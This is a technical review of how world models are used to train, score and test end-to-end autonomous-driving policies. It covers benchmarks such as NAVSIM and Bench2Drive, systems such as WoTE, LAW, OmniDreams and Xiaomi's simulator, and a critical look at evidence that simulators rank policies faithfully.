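The usual planning test, open-loop evaluation on nuScenes, can't show which of these uses works, partly because a planner needs very little information to do well on it. If a car is travelling at a steady 10 metres per second, a planner that continues at that speed will usually end up close to the human driver's position three seconds later. AD-MLP, which uses no camera images, matched DriveDreamer's average error, and BEV-Planner, which makes no forecast, had an average error within three centimetres of Drive-OccWorld's.

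Most of the nuScenes clips are also easy. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) call the dataset "overly simplistic" in *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model*. On an empty straight road, a planner gets the same score whether or not it can recognise pedestrians.

The third problem is that errors don't compound in an open-loop test. If a policy steers one degree too far left at 10 metres per second, its planned position after three seconds is 52 centimetres off. The test records that error and returns to the recorded path. On a real road, a policy that never corrected the mistake would be 3.5 metres off after 20 seconds, about the width of a lane. A policy that would correct the drift can therefore get the same open-loop score as one that wouldn't.

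In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with three policies, UniAD, VAD and LTF. They reconstructed nuScenes scenes in a simulator and first kept the car on its recorded path. The policies' errors were almost the same with rendered images as with real ones. When UniAD drove by itself, its errors became much larger, especially for predictions further ahead. Poor rendering therefore doesn't explain the increase. Small early errors had taken the car to positions unlike those in UniAD's training data.

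The table shows how the policies did in closed-loop tests on 70 scenes. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a measure of safety and comfort.

| Policy | Route completed | Collision avoidance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.4% | 56.9 | 19.4 |
| VAD | 50.1% | 68.4 | 31.9 |
| LTF | 65.2% | 71.3 | 46.7 |
| AD-MLP | 13.4% | 80.2 | 6.5 |

AD-MLP is the best of the four at avoiding collisions because it barely moves. Lin and colleagues trained their version on simulated drives. The simulator records some false collisions because its vehicle outlines don't exactly match the real vehicles, but these don't explain why UniAD completed less than half of its route despite its small open-loop error.

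### NAVSIM, Bench2Drive and WOD-E2E

NAVSIM is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It uses recorded drives from the nuPlan dataset, selected to include fewer easy stretches of straight driving. The planner outputs a four-second trajectory, and a program checks what would happen if the car followed it. The result is the predictive driver model score, or PDMS:

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

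$NC$ stands for no at-fault collision, $DAC$ for staying in the drivable area, $EP$ for progress along the route, $TTC$ for keeping a safe time to collision and $C$ for comfort. A plan that makes 80% of the expected progress and is otherwise perfect scores 11/12, or about 92 out of 100. A plan that causes a collision with a cyclist scores zero regardless of its comfort score.

NAVSIM penalises planners that ignore the road. *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores of 21.6 for continuing at constant speed, 65.6 for a small network that receives only the car's own motion, and 84.0 for TransFuser, a standard planner that uses cameras and lidar. However, NAVSIM can't test whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes, because the planner never sees new images from the positions it would have reached.

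Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop. It has 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, each about 150 metres long with one dangerous situation. A policy succeeds on a route only if it gets a perfect driving score, and AD-MLP succeeds on none. The drawback is that the streets and traffic are artificial.

Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset contains about 4,000 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. Human raters scored several possible trajectories for the clips used in evaluation, and a planner does well if its trajectory is close to one they rated highly. Stopping behind a fallen cyclist and steering around at a safe distance could therefore both get a high score, whereas planners in an ordinary open-loop test are scored only against what the recorded driver did. But WOD-E2E is also open-loop, so it tests a planner's first response to a rare event and not what follows.

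### Scoring trajectories on the road

WoTE, a planner by Li, Wang and colleagues, predicts a separate future for each candidate trajectory, while Drive-OccWorld scores all the candidates for a step against the same forecast.

WoTE first turns camera images and lidar scans into a coarse bird's-eye-view grid of features, $B_t$, which can be as small as 8 × 8 cells. It starts from 256 typical trajectories, found by clustering human drives, and adjusts each one to the current scene. A transformer then takes the grid and the encoded trajectory $a_t^i$ and predicts both at a later moment:

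$$(B_{t+1}^i,\ a_{t+1}^i) = \mathcal{W}(B_t,\ a_t^i)$$

It does this twice, for two and four seconds ahead. A second network uses the present and predicted grids to estimate how closely the trajectory resembles human driving and how well it would score on each of the five parts of the NAVSIM score. The planner picks the trajectory with the best combined result.

Training such a model is difficult because a recording shows only one future. Li, Wang and colleagues used the nuPlan simulator to calculate how the scene would look from above for each of the typical trajectories and how each trajectory would score. The world model therefore learns from trajectories that nobody drove, but its predictions of how traffic responds can only be as accurate as the simulator's.

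They also tested the contribution of the forecast by removing it.

| How WoTE chooses | Collision avoidance | Time to collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory, no scoring | 96.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |
| Scores candidates from the present scene | 97.1 | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Scores candidates from present and predicted scenes | 98.0 | 93.4 | 85.6 |

Scoring several candidate trajectories accounts for almost half of the improvement and doesn't need a world model. The predicted scenes add another 2.4 points. The prediction at two seconds matters because a trajectory can end in a safe place and still hit a cyclist on the way. Without it, predicting the scene at four seconds gives a score of only 84.0.

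These runs were shorter than the full training, and the version without scoring, which is TransFuser, did three points worse than its published result. The gain might be smaller over a fully trained baseline.

WoTE also did well with 1,024 typical trajectories that it hadn't seen in training. These trajectories came from human drives too, so the test doesn't cover the violent swerves on which occupancy forecasters fail.

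The closed-loop evidence is much thinner. On Bench2Drive, WoTE raised the driving score of an existing planner, TCP, from 59.90 to 61.71, and its success rate from 30.00% to 31.36%, or three more routes out of 220. WoTE added both scoring and forecasting to the planner, so the comparison doesn't show whether the forecast contributed anything.

### Prediction as a training exercise

LAW, the system that Li, Fan and colleagues developed, uses its world model only during training. An encoder turns the current camera images into feature vectors $v_t^1, \dots, v_t^L$, from which the planner calculates the future positions of the car, $w_t$. The world model comes after this. A small network combines each feature vector with the planned positions, and a transformer predicts the feature vectors of the next frame, $\hat v_{t+1}^i$. Training reduces the difference between these and the features that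 the encoder extracts from the real next frame:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert \hat v_{t+1}^i - v_{t+1}^i \rVert_2$$

As a car approaches a parked van, the van grows in the image at a rate that depends on its distance and the car's speed. The network can't predict this growth well unless its features contain some information about distance, and the planner uses the same features to choose a path. Training the network to predict the next frame needs no labels, because that frame is already in the recording.

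The planned positions don't depend on the predicted features, so developers can delete the world model after training without changing how the car drives. The world model therefore adds no planning time, but the car can't use it to compare two manoeuvres.

LAW scores 84.6 on NAVSIM, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists World4Drive, another planner with a latent world model, at 85.1. Both scores are close to TransFuser's 84.0, and the systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to prediction. The DriveDreamer-Policy experiment is more informative because it compared the same planner with and without world-model training.

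### A video generator as the backbone of a policy

OmniDreams is Nvidia's driving video model, intended mainly as a simulator. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the developers also turned it into a driving policy. They call the result a world-action model, meaning a network that learns both to predict scenes and to choose actions.

The planner keeps the video network, which has about two billion parameters, and adds a "history token" to each frame, a list of numbers that encodes the car's movement over the past 1.6 seconds. The token can draw on information from the current and earlier frames. The video network's output at the token's position guides a much smaller network, which starts from noise and refines it in four steps into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

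During training, the model removes noise from both the video and the path. The noise level in each varies independently, so the model learns to plan from video that ranges from clear to very noisy. On the road, it doesn't generate video. The large network processes the recent frames once, and the small path network runs four times. The policy uses what the network learned from generating video, but it doesn't predict and compare the results of several manoeuvres.

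The developers compared this policy with Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia's research policy based on a vision-language model, in 20-second closed-loop drives through 574 scenes. Alpamayo has about ten billion parameters, five times as many as this policy.

| Collisions | Alpamayo 1.5 | OmniDreams policy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Front | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Side | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Rear | 5.3% | 3.0% |

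About 85% of the improvement comes from rear collisions. Front collisions, which are more likely to be the policy's fault, fell by the equivalent of about one scene in the whole test. The simulator can take the paths of other vehicles from recordings, and a recorded car doesn't slow down if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the original driver did. The new policy may therefore have fewer rear collisions partly because it keeps closer to the recorded speed. The protocol also counts incidents only while the ego vehicle is within four metres of its recorded path, so it barely tests large detours.

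The result doesn't isolate the effect of learning to generate video either, because the OmniDreams policy also receives image features from DINOv2, a public vision network, and has a different network for generating paths. The two policies also learned from different training scenes, although the test excluded those used to train the OmniDreams policy. The OmniDreams policy uses two forward-facing cameras and Alpamayo uses four, but this probably doesn't explain the OmniDreams policy's lead, since Alpamayo did worse when limited to the same two. A fair test would train the same two-billion-parameter network to drive without first training it to generate video. The developers call the results preliminary.

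*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Xiaomi added features from its video model to a planner and kept the rest of the planner, the training data and the training budget the same. The NAVSIM score rose from 94.9 to 95.3. The added features helped the car get further along its route (progress rose from 92.8 to 93.6) but did not reduce collisions (collision avoidance stayed at 99.1), and the score for time to collision fell slightly, from 97.0 to 96.6.

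Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the video model, because the version that had it could also use information about depth and object outlines. The planner in both versions also contained V-JEPA 2, a network that learned from video by predicting missing parts, so the baseline already had some of the same kind of training.

### Practice inside a generated world

A policy that only imitates human drivers gets little training in recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning can provide that training, but trial and error on public roads would risk crashes.

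In Xiaomi's version, the policy receives generated camera images and outputs a trajectory. Ordinary equations of motion determine where the car ends up, and the world model generates what its cameras would see from there. A program then calculates a reward from progress, comfort, staying on the road and distance from other road users. If $t_{\min}$ is the shortest time to a collision in seconds, the corresponding part of the reward is

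$$r_{\text{TTC}} = \frac{t_{\min}}{1.5} - 2 \qquad \text{for } 1.5 \le t_{\min} \le 3$$

The penalty is 0 at three seconds or more, 0.67 at two seconds and the full 1 at 1.5 seconds or less. A collision adds another penalty point, before weighting.

A standard method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then updates the policy. It increases the main term

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

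where $A_t$ measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and $\rho_t$ is the new probability of that action divided by the old one. If early braking worked better than expected, the update makes it more likely. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the policy gains nothing from raising that probability by more than 20% in one update, which prevents a few lucky drives from changing it too much.

The program detects collisions by checking whether the vehicles' outlines overlap, not by examining the generated images. Hitting a car therefore still counts as a collision even if the car fades out of the video before the impact. This removes one way for a policy to exploit the model's errors, although the policy can still learn from bad images to react to the wrong things.

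The strongest baseline collided in 12 of 1,000 test scenes (1.2%), compared with 4 (0.4%) for the policy after this training, while progress hardly changed (84.7% and 84.5%). With so few collisions, chance may explain part of the difference. The tests also appear to have used the same simulator as the training, so the policy may have adapted to it. In one published example, the baseline waits behind a stopped vehicle until another car hits it from behind, although a real driver in that car would probably have braked.

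Evidence from real roads is limited. *X-World 1.6* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, describes a similar method, RoXDrive, which keeps the world model fixed and trains the policy with rewards for safety, progress, comfort and lane position. XPeng's training system is running, and the company's road testers report better driving, but XPeng gives no measurements. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from the developers of the driver-assistance system openpilot, reports that policies trained in learned simulators can assist drivers on real roads, though these policies control only the steering.

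Developers can also get much of this practice without generating video:

- Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, replayed recorded traffic and modelled only the ego vehicle. They calculated the long-term value of each possible action and trained a camera-based policy on the results. It took first place on the CARLA leaderboard, although the method assumes that other road users never react to the car.
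- Lin and colleagues used their reconstruction-based simulator to record what happened when UniAD's trajectories were turned, shortened or slightly disturbed. From this they trained one network to suggest corrections and another to estimate their long-term value. UniAD's driving score rose from 19.4 to 66.4 on familiar scenes and from 22.2 to 60.9 on new ones, though all the tests used the same simulator as the training.
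- *DriveZero* (2026) first trains a policy by reinforcement learning on compact descriptions of the scene, built from nuPlan recordings. A camera-based planner then learns from that policy's drives instead of from human ones.

DriveZero scores 94.8 on NAVSIM, half a point below Xiaomi's best planner. The DriveZero paper argues that reinforcement learning needs a very large number of drives, which take much less compute to simulate without images.

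### What each use costs in the car

| Use | Example | What runs in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring candidates | WoTE | The planner and its world model, 18.7 ms for 256 candidates |
| Training objective | LAW | The planner alone |
| Pretrained backbone | OmniDreams policy | A network of two billion parameters once per plan, and a small one four times |
| Practice environment | Xiaomi's trained policy | The policy alone |

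WoTE is fast because its grid is tiny and the graphics card processes all the candidates in parallel. Going from 64 candidates to 256 adds only 1.5 milliseconds. IR-WM takes about 700 milliseconds per plan, although on different hardware and with a much finer grid.

When a planner practises in generated video, the extra computation happens in the training centre rather than in the car. On a single graphics card, Xiaomi's model takes about 1.7 seconds to generate one short chunk of video for seven cameras, and the company speeds this up by spreading the work over eight cards. A training run needs many thousands of these chunks.

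### How much does the world model add?

The best planners, both with and without world models, now score far higher on NAVSIM than WoTE and LAW did. These results come from the publications above, including Xiaomi's comparison.

| Planner | Use of a world model | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| LAW | Training objective | 84.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | None | 86.5 |
| WoTE | Scores candidates | 88.3 |
| DrivoR | None | 93.7 |
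| Drive-JEPA | Latent world model | 93.7 |
| DriveZero | None, but learns from simulated drives | 94.8 |
| Human driver | None | 94.8 |
| Xiaomi, without video model | None | 94.9 |
| Xiaomi, with video model | Backbone features | 95.3 |

Neither planners with world models nor those without them clearly rank higher. DrivoR and Drive-JEPA have the same score, and DriveZero beats every planner with a world model except Xiaomi's.

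Xiaomi's planner has a higher total score than the human drivers because it makes more progress, not because it drives more safely. The human drivers score 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and lose points almost entirely for progress, where they score 87.5. Xiaomi's planner scores 93.6 for progress but slightly below 100 on all three safety measures. At this level, a higher total can mean only that the car drives further in four seconds.

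Comparisons that change little besides the world model are more useful than the ranking. WoTE gained 2.4 points from its forecast, DriveDreamer-Policy 1.2 from learning to generate depth and video, and Xiaomi's planner 0.4 from its video features. The gains shrink as the baselines improve, partly because there is less left to gain. They close 14%, 10% and 8% of the gap between each baseline and a full score. World models therefore seem to help modestly, but none of these three comparisons is closed-loop.

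Bench2Drive scores have risen even faster. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports a driving score of 97.71, compared with WoTE's 61.71 in 2025, though on a later version of the benchmark. It adds software to existing driving models to select tasks from current observations. One of those models, AutoMoT, scored 97.63 without this software on routes not used to develop ROSE-Drive. On Fail2Drive, a benchmark of long-tail conditions, AutoMoT scored only 79.46, and the added software raised this to 91.75. A nearly perfect score on Bench2Drive therefore doesn't mean that a policy can handle rare events, and WoTE's two-point gain is weak evidence of what a world model would add to today's policies.

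### Does the forecast need to be occupancy?

*Latent-WAM* (2026) groups driving world models by whether they predict video, 3D space or only internal features. For planning, the main argument for explicit occupancy is that engineers can check which voxels worsened a trajectory's score. They can also add a rule, such as keeping a metre away from pedestrians, without retraining the network.

The other advantage of a grid is that a program can calculate exactly where a wall should appear after the ego vehicle moves, whereas a network that works with internal features has to learn this from examples. This matters most for unusual manoeuvres, where simply shifting the last grid gave better forecasts than any of the learned models.

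Internal features take less computation than voxels and can hold information that voxels leave out, such as brake lights. They also don't require the model to give an uncertain scene definite labels. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that rules applied to detected objects and maps are sensitive to perception errors. In their comparison, UniAD and PARA-Drive use rules to check trajectories against occupancy maps. They score 83.4 and 84.0 on NAVSIM, no better than TransFuser, which makes no such check. The systems differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the check is useless. In the IR-WM ablation, which is a more direct test, selecting trajectories by occupancy reduced the planning error by only a centimetre, but the ablation didn't measure collisions.

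WoTE's predictions can be partly inspected. It is trained to turn its predicted features into a labelled overhead map, which an engineer can check. But the network that scores trajectories uses the features, not the map, so it could give a trajectory a good score even when the map correctly shows a cyclist in the car's path.

None of the closed-loop results discussed here isolates the benefit of forecasting occupancy. OccWAM reports state-of-the-art driving on Bench2Drive, but this result is for the whole system. A direct test would compare four versions of a system with the same encoder and planner, each using a different input: forecast occupancy, predicted features, present features only, or the present occupancy grid shifted along each candidate trajectory. If the last version avoided as many collisions as the first, the benefit would come from geometry and not from predicting what other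 road users will do.

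## Testing a driving policy inside a generated world

NVIDIA built OmniDreams mainly to supply camera images for closed-loop tests. In these tests, it runs with Alpamayo, the driving policy under test, and AlpaSim, an open-source simulator that tracks where everything is.

### One cycle of the loop

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second when another car starts to cut in. With four cameras, one cycle covers 16 video frames, or 0.53 seconds of driving. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes these steps:

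1. The policy receives the latest camera images and outputs a trajectory.
2. AlpaSim's controller and physics modules calculate where the ego vehicle will go. AlpaSim also obtains the other road users' movements for the same half-second.
3. A renderer draws this scene as an outline video for each camera, with lane lines, crossings, signs and a shaded box for each road user.
4. OmniDreams generates 16 realistic frames per camera to match the outlines. It also uses a text prompt, which sets the weather and the light, and its stored results from recent frames. In the first cycle, it starts from a real image of the scene.
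5. AlpaSim passes each frame to the policy at the moment when a real camera would have taken it, and the cycle starts again.

If the policy brakes, the other car's box is further away in the next outline, and OmniDreams draws a smaller car.

The policy and the image generator are learned, while the ego vehicle's motion and the outlines are calculated explicitly, so AlpaSim keeps a reliable record of positions. If a lorry hides the other car for three seconds, the car still reappears in the right place.

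The OmniDreams outlines show traffic lights in grey, so their colour apparently has to come from earlier frames or the prompt. XPeng's simulator, described in *X-World 1.6*, receives the colour of each light for every frame, which makes it better suited to testing whether a policy stops at red.

The paths of other cars come from outside OmniDreams. They can come from a recording, in which case the cars don't react to the policy. AlpaSim can also use a traffic model, which plans the paths during the test and lets the cars respond, but the result depends on how well that model imitates real drivers. NVIDIA says that generated pedestrians can change their behaviour as the car approaches, but as long as a box fixes a pedestrian's position, only posture and gait can change.

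The developers also trained a version with the boxes of moving objects randomly removed, so it can move objects that have no box. A tester could edit an elephant into the first image and have the model generate its movement. But AlpaSim would have no record of the elephant, so a collision check that compares outlines would not detect a collision with it.

Generating 16 frames at a time also delays the policy's reactions. OmniDreams can't draw a chunk until AlpaSim has every position in it, so the paths of the ego vehicle and other road users are fixed for the whole half-second. If a pedestrian appears just after a chunk begins, the policy can't change course until the next one, and by then the car has travelled up to 5.3 metres. The simulator, rather than the policy, may therefore be the cause of a late reaction.

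### Generating video before the future is known

Most video diffusion models produce a whole clip at once, and each frame can draw on later frames as well as earlier ones. A simulator can't do this, because the later frames depend on actions that the policy hasn't chosen yet. OmniDreams generates the chunks $x^1, \dots, x^T$ in order, each from the ones before it:

$$p(x^1,\dots,x^T) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

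The formula leaves out the outlines and the prompt. The developers started with Cosmos, Nvidia's general video model, and retrained it with a mask that blocks later frames. In this stage, called Diffusion Forcing, each frame gets its own random amount of noise, so the model learns to continue from both clean and noisy earlier frames.

Losing access to later frames made the video worse. A vehicle detector's average precision on the single-camera model's output fell from 0.378 to 0.221. Further training raised it to 0.400, partly because the developers chose its clips carefully.

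*ZYT-World* (2026), by the ZYT AI Team, reports a similar loss that later training didn't repair. Its developers turned a model that generates whole clips in 40 denoising steps into one that generates them in order in a single step. They then ran an object detector on generated video and the matching real video, and the agreement score between the two sets of detections fell from 0.712 to 0.581. A four-step version did no better (0.567), so cutting the last few steps doesn't explain the loss. The developers emphasise that the fast model keeps over 90% of the original's pixel-similarity scores, but a driving policy probably depends more on whether it can recognise a car in the right place.

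To continue a video, the network compares each part of the new frames with parts of earlier ones. OmniDreams stores the intermediate results for earlier frames (keys and values) in a fixed-size cache, because recalculating them all would make each chunk of video slower to generate than the last. With four cameras, the cache covers 32 frames, about one second. The first frame of the drive also stays available as an anchor.

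Anything that has been out of view for longer can influence the picture only indirectly. The car that the lorry hid will reappear in the right place, because AlpaSim kept its box, but it may have changed from silver to white. ZYT-World has an extra memory that, when the car being driven returns to a street, retrieves stored images taken within 20 metres and 45 degrees of the current view. X-World also keeps a record longer than one chunk, but its developers say it still can't always restore what was there after a long occlusion.

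### Drift

Errors build up in any rollout, and a model trained only on recordings was never trained to continue from its own flawed frames.

The main remedy is to let the model practise on its own output. In Self Forcing, the method that OmniDreams uses, the model generates a clip chunk by chunk, as it would in a test, and two other networks assess the result. One represents real video and stays fixed. The other keeps learning what the generator's current videos look like. Both receive a noisy copy $\hat x_t$ of the clip, and training pushes the generator's output in the direction

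$$f_{\text{real}}(\hat x_t, t) - f_{\text{generated}}(\hat x_t, t)$$

If the generated roads turn greyer over time, the second network learns to reproduce that greyness and the first doesn't, so the difference between them shows how to correct the colour. This works without a matching recording, which doesn't exist for the generated car's drive.

The first version still deteriorated when it ran longer than the clips the fixed network had learned from, so the developers trained a fixed network on longer clips and continued from there. They measured the effect by calculating FVD (lower is better) for each five-second stretch of 20-second videos.

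| Fixed network trained on | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips | 109 | 183 | 258 | 409 |
| Longer clips | 96 | 151 | 203 | 268 |

The longer clips helped a lot, but FVD in the last stretch is still 2.8 times as high as in the first. NVIDIA reports rollouts of several minutes without obvious visual collapse. Avoiding obvious collapse is a low standard for a test, since a policy could fail after 18 seconds partly because the images have become less realistic. Testers could check for this by seeing whether failures become more common towards the end of drives.

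Other systems also drift. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, the FID for six-camera video on nuScenes (lower is better) rises from 19.6 for 21-frame clips to 58.9 for 211-frame clips. XPeng changed Self Forcing so that training on an error in a later chunk also corrects how the model generates the earlier chunk that led to it. This reduced the average difference in an object's position between cameras from 18.1 to 16.9 centimetres, but hardly changed how well objects kept their appearance.

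Drift can also affect where the car seems to be. *HelloWorld* used software to recover the camera's path from generated single-camera videos and compared it with the requested path. On real driving scenes, the average error was 0.68 metres over 29 frames and 5.6 metres over 100. Some of this error may come from the path-recovery software, and the tested version didn't yet use maps or boxes, which should help hold the scene in place. But if the picture shows the car five metres from its position in the simulator's records, a policy can steer correctly by the picture and still be penalised for leaving the road.

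### Speed

Ordinary diffusion takes dozens of passes through a large network, but the Self Forcing stage also trains OmniDreams to use only two. On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 graphics processors (GPUs), it generates a 16-frame chunk for four cameras in 151 milliseconds, or 105 frames per second for each camera, which is 3.5 times the video's 30 frames per second. On one GPU, the same chunk takes 1.3 seconds. With 16 GPUs, generating the images for 500 drives of 20 seconds each would take about 47 minutes, not counting the time to run the policy and AlpaSim.

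NVIDIA bases its statement that "making the model real-time did not cost quality" on scores from a slower configuration than the one it timed. Those scores, which include an FVD of 24.8 (lower is better), used the original decoder, the network that turns the model's compressed output into pixels. The speed measurements used a lighter decoder, which raises FVD to 45.4 and lowers average precision for vehicle detection from 0.400 to 0.376.

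The next table compares three simulators from 2026. "Generated at once" is the smallest stretch of video for which the model needs new instructions.

| Simulator | Cameras | Denoising steps | Generated at once | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDreams | 4 | 2 | 16 frames (0.53 s) | 105 frames per second on 16 GPUs |
| OmniDreams, single-camera | 1 | 2 | 8 frames (0.27 s) | 68 frames per second on one GPU |
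| ZYT-World | 7 | 1 | 4 frames (0.4 s) | 4 frames per second on two GPUs |
| X-World 1.6 | 7 | 4 | 1 frame | 1.3 frames per second on four accelerators, shared by 12 tests |

ZYT-World describes its model as working frame by frame and OmniDreams as working in chunks. However, each of ZYT-World's "frames" is a compressed unit that covers four ordinary frames of 10-frames-per-second video. The policy can therefore act every 0.4 seconds, which is only slightly more often than in OmniDreams with four cameras and less often than in OmniDreams with one. If ZYT-World's speed figure counts ordinary frames, the model generates video slower than real time.

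HelloWorld takes four denoising steps, compared with 20 for its teacher model. *ZYT-World* lists HorizonDrive, a simulator trained on nuScenes, as another four-step system that can run for minutes at resolutions up to 384 by 768 pixels.

X-World can take new instructions for every frame because it recalculates the current eight-frame block each time, which is slow. With 12 tests sharing the hardware, the median step takes 8.7 seconds, so a 20-second drive with ten steps per second would take about 29 minutes. The delay doesn't affect the result, because the simulated clock can be paused until the next image is ready. Speed mainly determines how many tests a company can run. It is essential when a person drives in the simulator, which OmniDreams also allows, or when the policy runs on the car's real computer.

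### Near the recorded route and far from it

AlpaSim normally gets its images from NuRec, Nvidia's reconstruction-based simulator. The OmniDreams paper compares how well NuRec and OmniDreams perform when the policy leaves the recorded route. Policies drove in each simulator, and both systems then generated video for every saved path. The videos were grouped by average distance from the recorded route and compared with real recordings using FVD.

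NuRec and OmniDreams performed about equally near the route. Further away, NuRec's FVD rose sharply, while OmniDreams's stayed much more stable. When a reconstruction is viewed from a new angle, surfaces that the cameras never recorded look blurred or are missing. Reconstruction also renders moving limbs poorly, so generated pedestrians look more natural.

FVD doesn't measure whether a realistic image is accurate. Suppose the recorded car drove straight across a junction, and the policy turns right. NuRec would show a smeared street. OmniDreams would show a convincing street with invented houses and perhaps a hedge blocking the view of the next crossing. This is good enough to test whether a policy can handle side streets in general, but not whether the car would have a clear view of the next crossing on the real street.

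Near the recorded route, reconstruction shows the actual place, and it needs much less computation once the 3D model exists. OmniDreams needs only a first image and a map with boxes, so developers can test in places they have not reconstructed.

Several developers now combine reconstruction with generation. One version of OmniDreams removes blur and ghosting from reconstructed images by starting from the flawed rendering instead of random noise. X-World can use a reconstruction as a reference for buildings and roadside objects while it generates the traffic. To train it to do this, XPeng rendered about a million reference videos along paths that differed from the recorded ones and used the real recordings as the target output. The model learned to take the look of the place from the reference and the car's movement from its instructions. Xiaomi also feeds renderings of a 3D reconstruction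 into its generator. In all these systems, the generator still has to invent whatever the original cameras did not capture.

### Does the simulator put policies in the right order?

Realistic images are useful for testing only if policies drive in the simulator much as they do on the road. *HelloWorld* distinguishes interactive video generation from a validated driving simulator, which also needs vehicle dynamics, traffic that reacts and measurements with a policy in control. *ZYT-World* likewise states that its image-quality scores can't replace closed-loop tests of a policy.

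The OmniDreams developers did run such tests. Four policies each drove through 501 scenes, for 20 seconds per scene, once with NuRec's images and once with OmniDreams's. Three were versions of Alpamayo 1.5 that used four, two or one of its cameras, and the fourth was a driving policy the developers had made from OmniDreams itself. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order by collisions and departures from the road: the OmniDreams policy was best, followed by Alpamayo with four cameras, two cameras and one. The paper calls this "direct evidence" that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world.

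A random ordering of the four policies would match the reference order one time in 24, or about 4% of the time. But the order was partly predictable, because a policy usually drives worse with fewer cameras, and almost any simulator with usable images should show this. If we take the order of the three Alpamayo versions for granted, the fourth policy can go in only four places, so a random guess would be right one time in four. The fourth policy may also have an advantage in OmniDreams, because it was developed from the same network that generates the images. It was also best in NuRec, so this advantage can't be the only reason it ranked first in OmniDreams, but agreement about first place is weaker evidence than it would be for an unrelated policy.

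A bigger problem is that the reference, NuRec, was also a simulator. The developers argue that NuRec is close to reality near the recorded route, and they counted incidents only within four metres of it. That is reasonable for the images, but both tests used the same traffic and physics programs. If these make cars brake too well or follow too closely, both simulators will have the same error and their results will still match. As in the comparison of collision rates, the four-metre limit also excludes large detours from the route, where generated images should be most useful.

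Chance may also have affected the order of the policies. For a policy with incidents in 25 scenes, or 5% of the total, the 95% margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. Running all the policies through the same scenes makes comparisons more precise than this margin implies, but small differences would still be uncertain.

### Xiaomi's comparison with real cars

In November 2026, Xiaomi reported testing six versions of its driving policy in both its simulator and real vehicles. It gives hazardous lane changes and late braking as examples of mistakes, and says that for each, the six versions ranked in the same order in the simulator as in real vehicles. The correlations were r = −0.88 for lane changes and r = −0.84 for late braking.

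The correlations are negative, even though *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* states that the orders matched. The paper doesn't name the two quantities, but both results can hold only if one quantity rises as driving improves and the other falls, such as a simulator score and the number of mistakes on the road. If Xiaomi had compared failure rates in the simulator with failure rates on the road, agreement would have given a positive correlation.

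Six points give a very rough estimate of a correlation. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts $r$ into a quantity $z$ with a nearly normal distribution:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{95\% interval: } z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = -0.88$, $z$ is −1.38. With $n = 6$, the margin is $1.96/\sqrt{3} = 1.13$, so the interval for $z$ runs from −2.51 to −0.24. Converting back gives a correlation between −0.99 and −0.24. For late braking, the interval is −0.98 to −0.09. Both intervals exclude zero, but the true correlation could be almost perfect or quite weak.

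These intervals also assume that the six versions are independent, but versions of one policy are not. If each version improved on the last, any simulator that registers general progress would produce a strong correlation, even if it could not tell a release candidate from the version before it, which is the comparison developers need most often. Xiaomi presents the two mistakes as examples, so the simulator may match road results less closely for other mistakes.

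Even so, this is better evidence than the OmniDreams comparison, because real traffic and physics determined the reference results. It would be more convincing if it included the test mileage, results for every kind of mistake, and policies from more than one developer.

XPeng checks whether a policy reacts to generated video as it does to real video. It runs the policy on both and measures the distance between the endpoints of the two predicted paths. The average distance was 20.9% smaller with X-World 1.6 than with version 1.0, and the share of cases in which the endpoints were within one metre of each other rose by 5.6 percentage points. XPeng doesn't give the distances themselves.

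XPeng's reviewers also judged how well each version of the simulator reproduced cases in which a policy had failed. The new version did better in 19% of cases, about the same in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%. "About the same" could mean that both versions reproduced the failure or that neither did, so these figures show that the simulator improved but not how often it reproduces a known failure.

### Why the right order is not enough

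A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still greatly misestimate how often they fail. This invented example shows failures per 1,000 drives for three policies, each tested in the same two simulators.

| Policy | On the road | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Second | 2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Third | 4 | 40 | 0.4 |

Both simulators rank the policies correctly, and their results have a correlation of exactly 1 with the road results. But if a company accepts at most three failures per 1,000 drives, it should approve the first two policies for release and reject the third. It would reject all three based on simulator A's results and approve all three based on simulator B's. The company can use a correct ranking to choose between two versions of a policy, but it needs the actual failure rate to decide whether to release one.

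If a company knew that simulator B reports only a tenth of the true failures, it could correct for the error. Measuring that error requires road data on the same kind of failure. A test fleet can collect enough cases of late braking, but collisions are far too rare. The correction for late braking may not apply to collisions, because a simulator can undercount one and overcount the other.

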